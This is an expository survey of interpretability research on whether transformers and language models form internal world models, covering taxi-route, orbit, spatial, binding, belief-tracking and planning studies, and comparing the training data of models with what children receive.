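The routes imply streets that don't exist, even though the map is accurate, because of how the model stores the map. The model has 4,516 intersection features, but its 1,600-dimensional space has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other. In addition, 90 percent of the features' variation lies in 244 dimensions. The features therefore overlap. Researchers call this superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

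The cost is interference, because whenever one feature is active, the features that overlap with it also appear active to some degree. An intersection's feature is on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour. If the true intersection has strength s, the neighbour therefore registers at about

s × cos 48° ≈ 0.67s

At a strength of 450, which is about normal, the true intersection leads its neighbour by about 150. Noise from other activity in the same space is about 50, too little to close the gap. At a strength of 170, typical of the worst failures, the lead is only 56, so noise can make a wrong intersection the strongest, sometimes one that hardly overlaps with the true one. The model then chooses a move that would be legal at a different intersection.

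Such errors are not random, which may explain why the control with random errors produced a much better map than the model did.

The position signal weakens when the taxi is in a situation that was rare in training. The places that Vafa and colleagues picked for the reconstructed map were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The model had learned from random walks, so it wandered too and could still be far from its destination after 60 moves. Only 0.1 percent of training positions were at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 to go. On the test rides, such positions made up 5.4 percent of all positions but accounted for 57 percent of the moves that left the street network. Still, only 8.5 percent of rides included such a move.

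The detours had a similar effect. A single forced move did not weaken the position signal, but repeated forced moves pushed the taxi away from its destination, leaving it far away late in the ride.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the feature for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11 after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, the share of successful detour rides from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This isn't a practical repair because it requires knowing where the taxi is, but it shows that the later layers work better when the position signal is strong. However, more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak signal may not be the only problem.

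Their reanalysis of the compression test is stronger evidence against the original interpretation. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the model's vectors placed both taxis at the same, correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.2 per thousand.

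The reanalysis overturns the inference from bad routes to a bad internal map, but it does not make the original measurements wrong. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world model as allowing all valid sequences of moves and no others, and the random-walk model still fails by that definition.

### Grouping places by what one can do there

Interference does less harm than it would if the features overlapped at random, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. Beckmann and colleagues grouped the intersections by their legal moves, which gave 104 groups, and found that 91 percent of features were closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. They call this "affordance packing". If the model confuses two intersections in the same group, its next move is still legal, and its record of earlier positions can then help it find the right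 place again. In most of the harmless mix-ups they examined, the two intersections allowed the same moves.

The grouping appears early in training. The researchers trained a smaller random-walk model and tested it at intervals. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, the model's features gave the right set of legal moves for 87 percent of intersections but reliably distinguished fewer than 9 percent of intersections from the others. The model learned which moves an intersection allowed before it learned to identify the intersection. This order makes sense because the network trains only to predict the next move, and intersections with the same exits call for similar predictions.

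### How the training routes shape the map

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the models that had learned from shortest routes.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections reliably identified | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleporting usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets recovered by the probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
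| Exact set of legal moves recovered | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Successful rides with detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The models trained on shortest routes learned direction well enough to use it, but they learned the street map poorly. Too little training can't explain this, because the traffic model processed 8.4 billion tokens in total, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. The map results probably exaggerate the gap with the random-walk model, though. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the method based on averages. But edits based on the probe moved the taxi less successfully, so much of the information the probe read may not have been in a form the model uses.

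An efficient route rarely doubles back, so a model can predict most of it by choosing moves towards the destination. In a random walk, any legal move may come next, so the model must track the taxi's location to predict which moves are possible. The same contrast appears in Othello, where the network trained on random games scored 98 percent on the compression test and the one trained on championship games scored zero.

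*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports further evidence from grids of four by four places. Each grid had new, arbitrary names for its places, so the models had to construct a map from the text they were reading rather than memorise one city. One model learned to continue random walks. To find the layer at which it no longer needed the list of directions, the researchers erased the vectors of all past direction words at successive layers, then had the model complete a loop of 4 to 12 steps. It was almost always wrong when they did this in early layers, and always right when they did it at layer 8 or later. By that layer, the model had combined the directions into a record of its position. In its last layers, representations of places with the same available moves clustered together, as in Manhattan.

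A model trained to find shortest paths never reached such a point and depended on the directions in every layer. It solved its own task perfectly on new grids, but found only 3.6 percent of the edge-to-edge paths on a five-by-five grid. Further training with random walks improved its results but not its method. The kind of walk may not be the only cause of the difference, because one model predicted the next step and the others planned a route.

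A good map does not guarantee good navigation, even among models trained on random walks, and navigation evidently keeps improving after the map is nearly complete. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained two smaller Manhattan models, one of which also learned to predict its own next internal vector. Their intersections are about as easy to identify as those of the large model, at 99.7 and 99.9 percent. Beckmann and colleagues found that on difficult rides the large model mistook its position in 1.5 percent of steps, and the smaller ones in 0.6 and 0.2 percent. Both smaller models also coped better with detours. These differences may be due to training, since the smaller models had processed six times as much text.

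### Orbits and new tasks

The Manhattan models always had the same task, even when the conditions changed. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network can apply what it has learned to a different task. The method rests on the idea that a learner's assumptions show in how it generalises from a few examples. It is called an inductive bias probe, although it does not read the network's vectors as other probes do.

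Their simplest case is a marker that moves along a line of five positions. From position 1, the instructions "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences, and have it label new ones. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. Let φ(x) be the position that sequence x leads to, and let m(x) be the label the fine-tuned network gives. Two quantities matter:

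respecting the state: P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing states: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

A network that relies on positions should give the same label to sequences that end at the same position, and should not consistently give the same label to sequences that end at different positions. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer scored 0.48 on the first requirement and 0.68 on the second, although its ordinary predictions were always legal. An LSTM, which carries a state forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

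For the main experiment, the researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of the planets' positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in new orbits. Newton's laws determine the next position from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. But when the researchers fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of these quantities, it made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

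They also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which follows

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between planet and sun. The network predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly after training on 1 percent of the true values. The researchers then had it predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not even depend on distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

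That comparison gives the simple method an advantage, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit and the network could hardly infer it from the positions. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The network's failure on our solar system is stronger evidence, because the planet's mass does not matter in that test. The researchers rescaled the forces within each system, so only the direction and distance of the sun mattered.

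In a smaller test, three commercial reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions and ten force values, and had to predict the remaining force values. The prompt did not identify the values as forces. Most of the results were poor, although the models' training texts contain plenty of physics.

Vafa and colleagues found that networks often generalise by grouping situations according to which tokens can legally come next, rather than from the true state. When they fine-tuned networks to reproduce an Othello board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They treat this as a sign that the networks use a coarser substitute for a world model. In the Manhattan model, similar grouping exists alongside an accurate map and makes its mistakes less harmful, so grouping alone is not evidence that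 a map is missing.

A model can score low on the inductive bias probe and still transfer some of what it learned to a new task. The transformer trained on Othello scored no better than an untrained one at respecting the state, and worse at distinguishing states. But when both learned to judge which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained model was right 95.6 percent of the time and the other 75.4 percent. The probe assigns random labels to whole boards, which makes it a harder test of transfer than comparing disc counts.

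### Whether the Manhattan reanalysis reaches the orbit result

Beckmann and colleagues explain why a network with an accurate map can fail at its own task in unfamiliar conditions. They did not examine the orbit model's internals or fine-tune the Manhattan model on a new task, so their explanation does not overturn the orbit result. The two failures may also have different causes, since the Manhattan model demonstrably represents the city's structure and sometimes fails to use it, while nobody has shown that the orbit model has a Newtonian representation.

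Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the inside of the orbit model in *From Kepler to Newton* and found a fault at its first step. The model receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the input indicates that neighbouring tokens represent neighbouring places. After training, a linear readout of the token vectors accounted for only 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates, so a circular orbit appeared in the readout as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, a network can't compute gravity. But this measurement covers only the vectors that enter the first layer. The model's predictions are so precise that later layers must distinguish places more finely, perhaps in a form that a linear readout misses.

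The researchers then trained new transformers on simpler orbits and gave them coordinates as plain numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. These networks could predict an orbit in two ways. One is to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. The other needs only the last two positions and the acceleration a due to gravity:

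r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The method the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it could read. With 100 positions, linear probes explained 99.8 percent of the variation in the shape of the ellipse and about 90 percent of the variation in the force. With only two, they explained about 90 percent for the ellipse and 99.9 percent for the force.

The networks with the longer context also made better predictions over long stretches. Training for accurate prediction therefore does not favor learning the force, even though the force would help with other problems in physics. An ellipse accurately describes an orbit, and a network can use it very reliably, but it does not specify how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

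Liu and colleagues used one planet per system and gave gravity the same strength everywhere, so their networks never had to infer a mass. They tested the networks only with linear probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning tests. It is still unknown whether a network whose force can be read by a linear probe could apply that force to a new task with few examples.

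## Internal models of the described world in general language models

Othello-GPT, the Manhattan models and the orbit model each trained on one kind of sequence, and the researchers knew exactly what situation produced each sequence. A general language model trains on text about almost everything, and no single situation determines what comes next. Researchers have looked inside such models for representations of where places are, how objects are arranged, who has what in a story and what the characters know.

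### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places and trained linear probes to read latitude and longitude from the vector at the last token of each name. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on. Other probes accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the years historical figures died, but only 36 percent of the variation in the coordinates of locations within New York City, many of them obscure. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

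The probe might have learned the map itself instead of reading it from the model. Suppose the model records only which country a place is in. A probe could learn to multiply each country's feature by that country's latitude, which would put every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on places there. They scored each guess by the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than the guess was, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model stores geography, because features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

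They also altered individual units that respond to place or date, and took the effects as evidence that the model uses those units. But they did not claim to have found a complete world model, since fixed coordinates don't represent how things change or what causes the changes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that counts of neighbouring words already contain this kind of rough geography.

### The arrangement of objects

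A scene described in the prompt is a better test, because the model can't have memorised it. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. They combined 61 objects and six spatial relations into sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of an internal model, because the sentence names the relation.

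The researchers therefore tested whether the model's directions for these relations behave like directions in space. If they do, "left" should be the opposite of "right", and the diagonal "above and to the right" should be the sum of "above" and "right". Both held well within a three-dimensional part of the vectors at layer 24. The opposite pairs were within about 12 degrees of being exact opposites, and the sums for diagonals were off by 6 degrees on average. In the full vectors, however, the same sums were off by 67 degrees, and "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees away from being opposites, so they were almost unrelated. The spatial axes are a small part of what the vectors contain, and the researchers had selected that part because it captured the differences between the relations.

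They then added one of these directions to the vector at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74 percent of 600 trials. The match rate was 100 percent for "above", "below" and "left", 79 percent for "right", 62 percent for "in front" and 5 percent for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to edit because it spans several tokens, but that can't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word.

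A bigger problem is that the model only had to name the direction the researchers had added. A vector that made the word "above" more likely, without changing an internal scene, would also pass the test. A harder test would ask a question whose answer uses different words, such as which object would fall if someone removed the other.

### Joining scattered statements into a map

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can combine statements from separate training texts into one layout. They scattered 1,024 invented places over a map measuring 100 by 100 kilometres. They then further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on sentences that gave the distance and compass direction between two places. The sentences contained no coordinates, and the researchers kept back some pairs for testing.

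| Pairs used in training | Error in distance, new pairs | Error in direction, new pairs | Average error of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.79% | 1.2 km |
| 60% | 0.85% | 3.67% | 1.3 km |
| 40% | 2.63% | 5.36% | 2.1 km |

The last column shows how accurately a probe located places that were not in its own training data. The probe was a small neural network, so it might have computed part of the answer itself, but it was off by 39 kilometres when the researchers applied it to the model from before this training. The model could not have answered questions about new pairs from memorised statements, so it must have combined what it had learned about different pairs.

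The model needed many statements to do this. There are about 524,000 pairs of places, and even the smallest training set covered about 210,000 of them, or about 400 for each place. One distance and one direction are enough to fix a new place relative to a known one, so 1,023 well-chosen statements would determine the whole map. Ordinary text seldom describes a town in this much detail. The model also lost its general language ability during training, which makes it more like Othello-GPT than like a general model that has learned the layout of a town.

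Next, Xia and colleagues trained the model on shortest routes along the roads of the same map, such as "go east on r3 for 3 km". In one version, the training routes avoided 200 of the places. The model then had to give routes between those places, which had appeared only in the earlier statements. It never produced the exact shortest route, but on average its routes began 5 kilometres from the right starting point and ended 10 kilometres from the right destination. For a model trained only on routes, both errors were about 50 kilometres. Part of the map had therefore carried over to a new task. When the training routes linked the 200 places to other places but not to each other, the model found 84 percent of the shortest routes between them.

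The model performed badly after detours. Xia and colleagues changed one step in each of 10,000 routes that it had got right. After a switch to a different road, the model chose a possible next road only 12 percent of the time and finished an average of 27 kilometres from the destination. It recovered better at points where the training routes often turned. Xia and colleagues conclude that its knowledge of the road network is fragmented. The Manhattan reanalysis gives reason for caution, because a model can fail after detours even when its internal map is accurate, and Xia and colleagues did not trace how their model uses its map.

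### Linking names to properties

To follow a story, a model has to keep track of facts that hold only in that text. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", it must connect Ann with pie, not jam. Researchers call this binding. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B labels people and objects by order of mention and uses the labels to look up the answer, but their stories had only two characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether such labels still work in longer lists.

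They compared three ways to retrieve an answer. The model could note which clause the question is about and fetch the answer from there. It could search for the position marked with the name in the question. Or it could use a pointer that leads directly to the answer word. To tell these apart, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
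- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the vector at the last token of the lower prompt, from just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the upper prompt. The new answer shows what the vector contained.

| What the vector contains | Answer to the upper prompt |
|---|---|
| "second clause" | jam |
| "Ann" | ale |
| pointer to "pie" | pie |

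In lists of 20 clauses, the models used all three methods. Clause number almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20 percent of answers, and many of the rest came from nearby clauses, as if the model's record of the position were blurred. The researchers combined the three methods in one formula and compared its predictions with the probabilities from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The similarity was 0.95, where 1 means identical. A formula based on clause number alone scored 0.44, lower than treating all clauses as equally likely (0.50). The same mixture of methods appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

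A model that reads from left to right needs the pointer to answer some questions. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because that word comes later. Attention therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". The model first has to find something at a later position that leads back to Tim.

To check that the vector held a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the swap with an answer, "cod", that did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not output "cod" after this swap, but it did when they took the vector from one layer higher, after retrieval.

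A label such as "second clause" records a fact about the text, not the person. If two texts describe the same people in different orders, the labels will differ even though the situation is the same, so they fall short of the consistency that an integrated world model requires. But the labels work for any names, so they can't be learned associations between particular words.

They are also less reliable in long texts. When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the clause number became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The search by name weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

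### What the characters know

To answer questions about beliefs, a model must also take into account what each character has seen. In the stories that Prakash and colleagues used, Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown" if Bob can't see her fill it, and "coffee" if the story says he can observe her actions.

The researchers traced how this sentence changes the answer in Llama 3 70B. They took vectors from a story in which Bob can see Carla and put them into a story in which he can't. Whether the answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee" depended on the vectors' position and layer.

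| Vectors replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer | 31 onwards |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did. Prakash and colleagues' explanation is that the model stores a marker for "Bob can see Carla" at the sentence and copies it to later words. Attention matches the two copies and brings back information about Carla, so replacing only one copy breaks the match. By layer 31, the information has reached the question, so replacing the vectors there is enough. The information may be Carla's order label, but the researchers could not confirm this because stories with two characters don't distinguish the possibilities.

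They also suggest why training would produce this arrangement. When a model reads a story, nothing yet indicates which questions will follow, so it helps to store facts with labels that can be used to retrieve them later. The model apparently computes what Bob believes about the cup when the question requires it, rather than keeping a finished account of his beliefs. Similarly, CodeLlama gathered the contents of a box only after the question identified the box.

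### Planning the end of a line

A model can also represent something it has not yet written, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the rhyme "rabbit" in the couplet about the carrot. To test whether a planned word affects the rest of the line, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended the next line with that word 70 percent of the time.

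The model usually changed the whole line to fit. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally ended the next line with "peaceful night". With the "green" features active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, suppressing "rabbit" changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

Other models have similar circuits, according to *What's the plan?* (2026), but their planning seems limited. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a" before the word, and removing the feature changes the output. In rhyming couplets, models often identify the rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Steering them towards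 a planned word elicited more planning, especially in larger models.

Planning shows that models compute results well before they use them. It is weaker evidence of a world model, because a model could represent the target word at the line break without representing a rabbit or its hunger.

### Features that serve several tasks

Lindsey and colleagues also found features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses in more than one language. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active for all three prompts. When the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although they had to activate the "synonym" features at six times their normal strength. Anthropic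 reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in this model as in a smaller one.

A clearer case of reuse is a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication, although the reference contains no explicit sum. The journal began around 1960, so its volume numbers and years differ by 1959, and 36 + 1959 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

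In this case, one representation demonstrably serves several tasks, but it represents a piece of arithmetic rather than a situation that the text describes.

### New structures that a model encodes but does not use

The addition feature developed over a long period of training. Models are much worse at reusing a structure that appears only in the current prompt. Given a random walk across a grid of words, the open models that Lepori and colleagues tested represented the grid's layout but often failed to apply a rule to that layout.

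The models struggled even with the much simpler task of replying with a valid next word for a walk in the user's message. They reliably gave a valid word when they continued the walk directly. Only a few tokens of instructions and formatting separated the walk from the reply, and the vectors mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases.

The 40 percent accuracy on four-by-four grids also looks less impressive for the rule "one step down", because a model that picked any neighbour from the walk would be right about 30 percent of the time. The researchers found one likely reason for the failures. The words' vectors reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples of the rule, where the model needed the grid's structure, than in the walk.

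Lepori and colleagues gave the same kind of task to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, four reasoning models from 2025 that write out a chain of thought before they answer. They did better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task when the prompt listed the words' coordinates, which shows they could work out the rule. When the researchers asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size, but the grading did not check whether they had put the words in the right squares.

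The written reasoning did not help consistently. Removing it made the Pro version worse but sometimes made the Flash version considerably better. The researchers had no access to these models' vectors, so they could not tell whether the models had encoded the grid but failed to use it, or had never encoded it properly. Stronger models have since replaced all four, and the result may not hold for the newer ones.

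Like Matsutani and colleagues, Lepori and colleagues added complete worked examples to the prompt, but their models still performed poorly. The two findings are compatible if such examples raise accuracy without making it high.

### Partial models or fragments

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Internal states must carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection, such as training. For the condition about structure, they cite an experiment with GPT-3, an older model trained only on text. After seeing a few examples of positions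 to the north and east in a small grid of numbers, GPT-3 could correctly describe positions to the south and west, including when the researchers rotated the grid.

On this view, language models build partial models of the world that work for some tasks and not for others. Failures in unfamiliar conditions don't refute it. Someone who gets lost after a road closure may still know most of the city. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether language models have minds. They leave open whether the models have stable goals, and they doubt that the Othello results show a grasp of physical causes, because the rules of the game resemble a grammar.

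Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) take the sceptical side in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. They argue that next-token training rewards a model for learning local regularities and gives it little reason to learn the global structure behind them. Lepori and colleagues add that a representation doesn't amount to a world model if the model can't use it. A sceptic can then describe the label for the second clause, the direction for "left" and the feature for a coming rhyme as separate devices that each help with one kind of prediction. On this view, they look like parts of a single model only because researchers search for them with a world model in mind.

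Zhong and colleagues cite the invalid routes generated by the Manhattan models to support their view, but those routes no longer show that the models' internal map was poor. The word-grid experiments support their view better, because the models' vectors contained the structure and the models still failed to apply it.

The disagreement is largely about how much a representation has to do. A representation that serves a single purpose can meet four of Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions. Only their condition about reasoning requires coherence across contexts. Their evidence that this condition is met comes from networks trained on one task, GPT-4's judgments about whether a home-made object counts as a mop, and the coordinates in Llama 2. None of this evidence tests whether the same representation supports several tasks.

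The sceptical reading does not easily explain the cases in which some learning transferred. A device that only completed sums would probably not supply the year of a journal volume, and a store of separate distances would probably not produce routes that come within a few kilometres of places no training route had visited. However, none of those routes was the shortest, so the transfer was incomplete.

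## How large the data gap with humans is, and what might explain it

Language models train on thousands to millions of times as many words as a person hears or reads, depending on the person and the model. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap comes from the way the models learn, and how much comes from word counts leaving out other information people learn from, such as what a child sees.

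### Counting words

The cognitive scientist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated upper and lower limits on how much language a person receives. Children hear between about 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much talk surrounds them. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year. Frank gives totals for ages 5 and 20, and the totals for age 12 can be calculated from his monthly rates.

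OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. The last two columns show these figures divided by the number of words.

| Person | Words | GPT-3 ratio | Qwen 3 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, keen reader | 400 million | 1,250 | 90,000 |
| Age 12, much talk | 144 million | 3,500 | 250,000 |
| Age 5, much talk | 60 million | 8,300 | 600,000 |
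| Age 20, little talk | 30 million | 17,000 | 1.2 million |
| Age 12, little talk | 14 million | 35,000 | 2.5 million |
| Age 5, little talk | 6 million | 83,000 | 6 million |

The ratios count each token as a word. Tokens are usually a little shorter, so the true ratios are slightly lower.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the leading models train on close to a million times as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. He assumes that people take in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood, and that the models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Only the upper part of that range gives a ratio near a million, and 36 trillion tokens would give 180,000.

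The learners compared here end up knowing different things. A large model's training text covers more languages, programming tools and professions than anyone could learn in a lifetime, so some of the extra data goes toward that breadth. Researchers can remove this difference by training a model on only as many words as a child encounters and testing what it has learned.

### What a model learns from a child's share of text

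The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, has entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13, or on 10 million words in a smaller track. The organisers supply a collection of speech to children, children's books, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopaedia articles. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the rules also let a model process each word only about ten times.

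In an August 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted in Wilkins's *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (2026), Frank said that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is a "nonsense generator". *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) gives a more detailed picture, with test results from a 705-million-parameter GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words from the 2026 BabyLM collection.

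| Test | Task | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of two | 50% | 69.1% |
| EWoK | Apply basic knowledge of the physical and social world | 50% | 50.1% |
| COMPS | Match concepts with their properties | 50% | 51.7% |
| Entity tracking | Say what a box contains after objects move | 20% | 14.2% |

The network had learned a fair amount of grammar, but these tests detected almost no knowledge of the world. On the test with boxes it did worse than chance, so it was probably biased toward some kind of wrong answer.

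The kind of text also matters. Similar models trained on 10 million words from Britannica, an encyclopaedia, scored 17 to 22 points higher on the box test than those trained on BabyLM text, but 7 to 8 points lower on grammar. A low score after training on one collection therefore doesn't show what a network can learn from 10 million words in general.

Models trained on 100 million words improve most at grammar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75 percent as the top English score on the competition's leaderboard for BLiMP, a grammar test, in early May 2026. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the best score in that track on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, was 59.5 percent, much closer to guessing. The 2025 results showed the same imbalance. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that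 some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on grammar, but all fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of broader language-understanding tasks. They also cite work in which models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children at recognising what speakers imply.

The small models also failed to learn new tasks from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to use such prompts for part of the testing, but dropped the plan because the ability did not emerge reliably. They point out that Olsson and colleagues' models formed induction heads only after processing more than a billion words, the limit for any entrant. That threshold comes from one family of training runs and may differ in others. Still, Frank notes that even children who hear relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

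Frank also mentions small models that write surprisingly competent stories after training on simple tales with a limited vocabulary. But a larger language model wrote those tales, so the small models benefit indirectly from the huge amount of text used to train the larger one.

### What the senses add

Children learn from their senses as well as from words. They see a dog while someone says "dog", and they drop cups and watch them fall. Frank lists this sensory experience among the likely reasons for the gap, because it connects words to things and provides evidence for theories of how the world works.

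In 2024 Yann LeCun estimated how much a four-year-old has seen. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours:

2 × 10⁶ × 10 × (16,000 × 3,600) ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

Ten trillion tokens at 2 bytes each take up 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child would have received about 57 times as much data as the language model.

LeCun's estimate of how much data each optic nerve fibre carries is probably too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006, and their results imply about 10 bits a second, an eighth of his figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene. If the second eye adds only 20 percent, a child receives about 300 terabytes in 200 million waking seconds, or roughly the first 12 years of life. A training set of 40 trillion tokens takes up 80 terabytes, which reduces the child's advantage to a factor of about 4. But much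 of each token is predictable from those before it, so the text contains only about 4 bits of information per token, and counting only that information raises the factor to 15.

Patel reaches the opposite result. He converts all sensory experience up to adulthood into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. By that count, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens receives hundreds or thousands of times more data than a person. The two estimates differ because most of what reaches the eye is repetition. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives about 700 million bits by the retinal figure and learns almost nothing. Nobody knows how much to deduct for this repetition, and the leading models now train on images as well as text.

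Patel's stronger reply is that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss much of this data. He gives no evidence for this. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues more carefully that deaf and blind people may do worse on language tasks but often have a normal ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, extends the argument to people who are both deaf and blind. He estimates, without having checked the figures, that more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain comes from vision, and more than 99.5 percent from vision and hearing combined.

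If that is right, the volume of sensory data can't explain human efficiency. Touch and movement may still matter, because a deafblind child can handle objects and discover what happens when she pushes them. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no figure for how much language they take in through signing.

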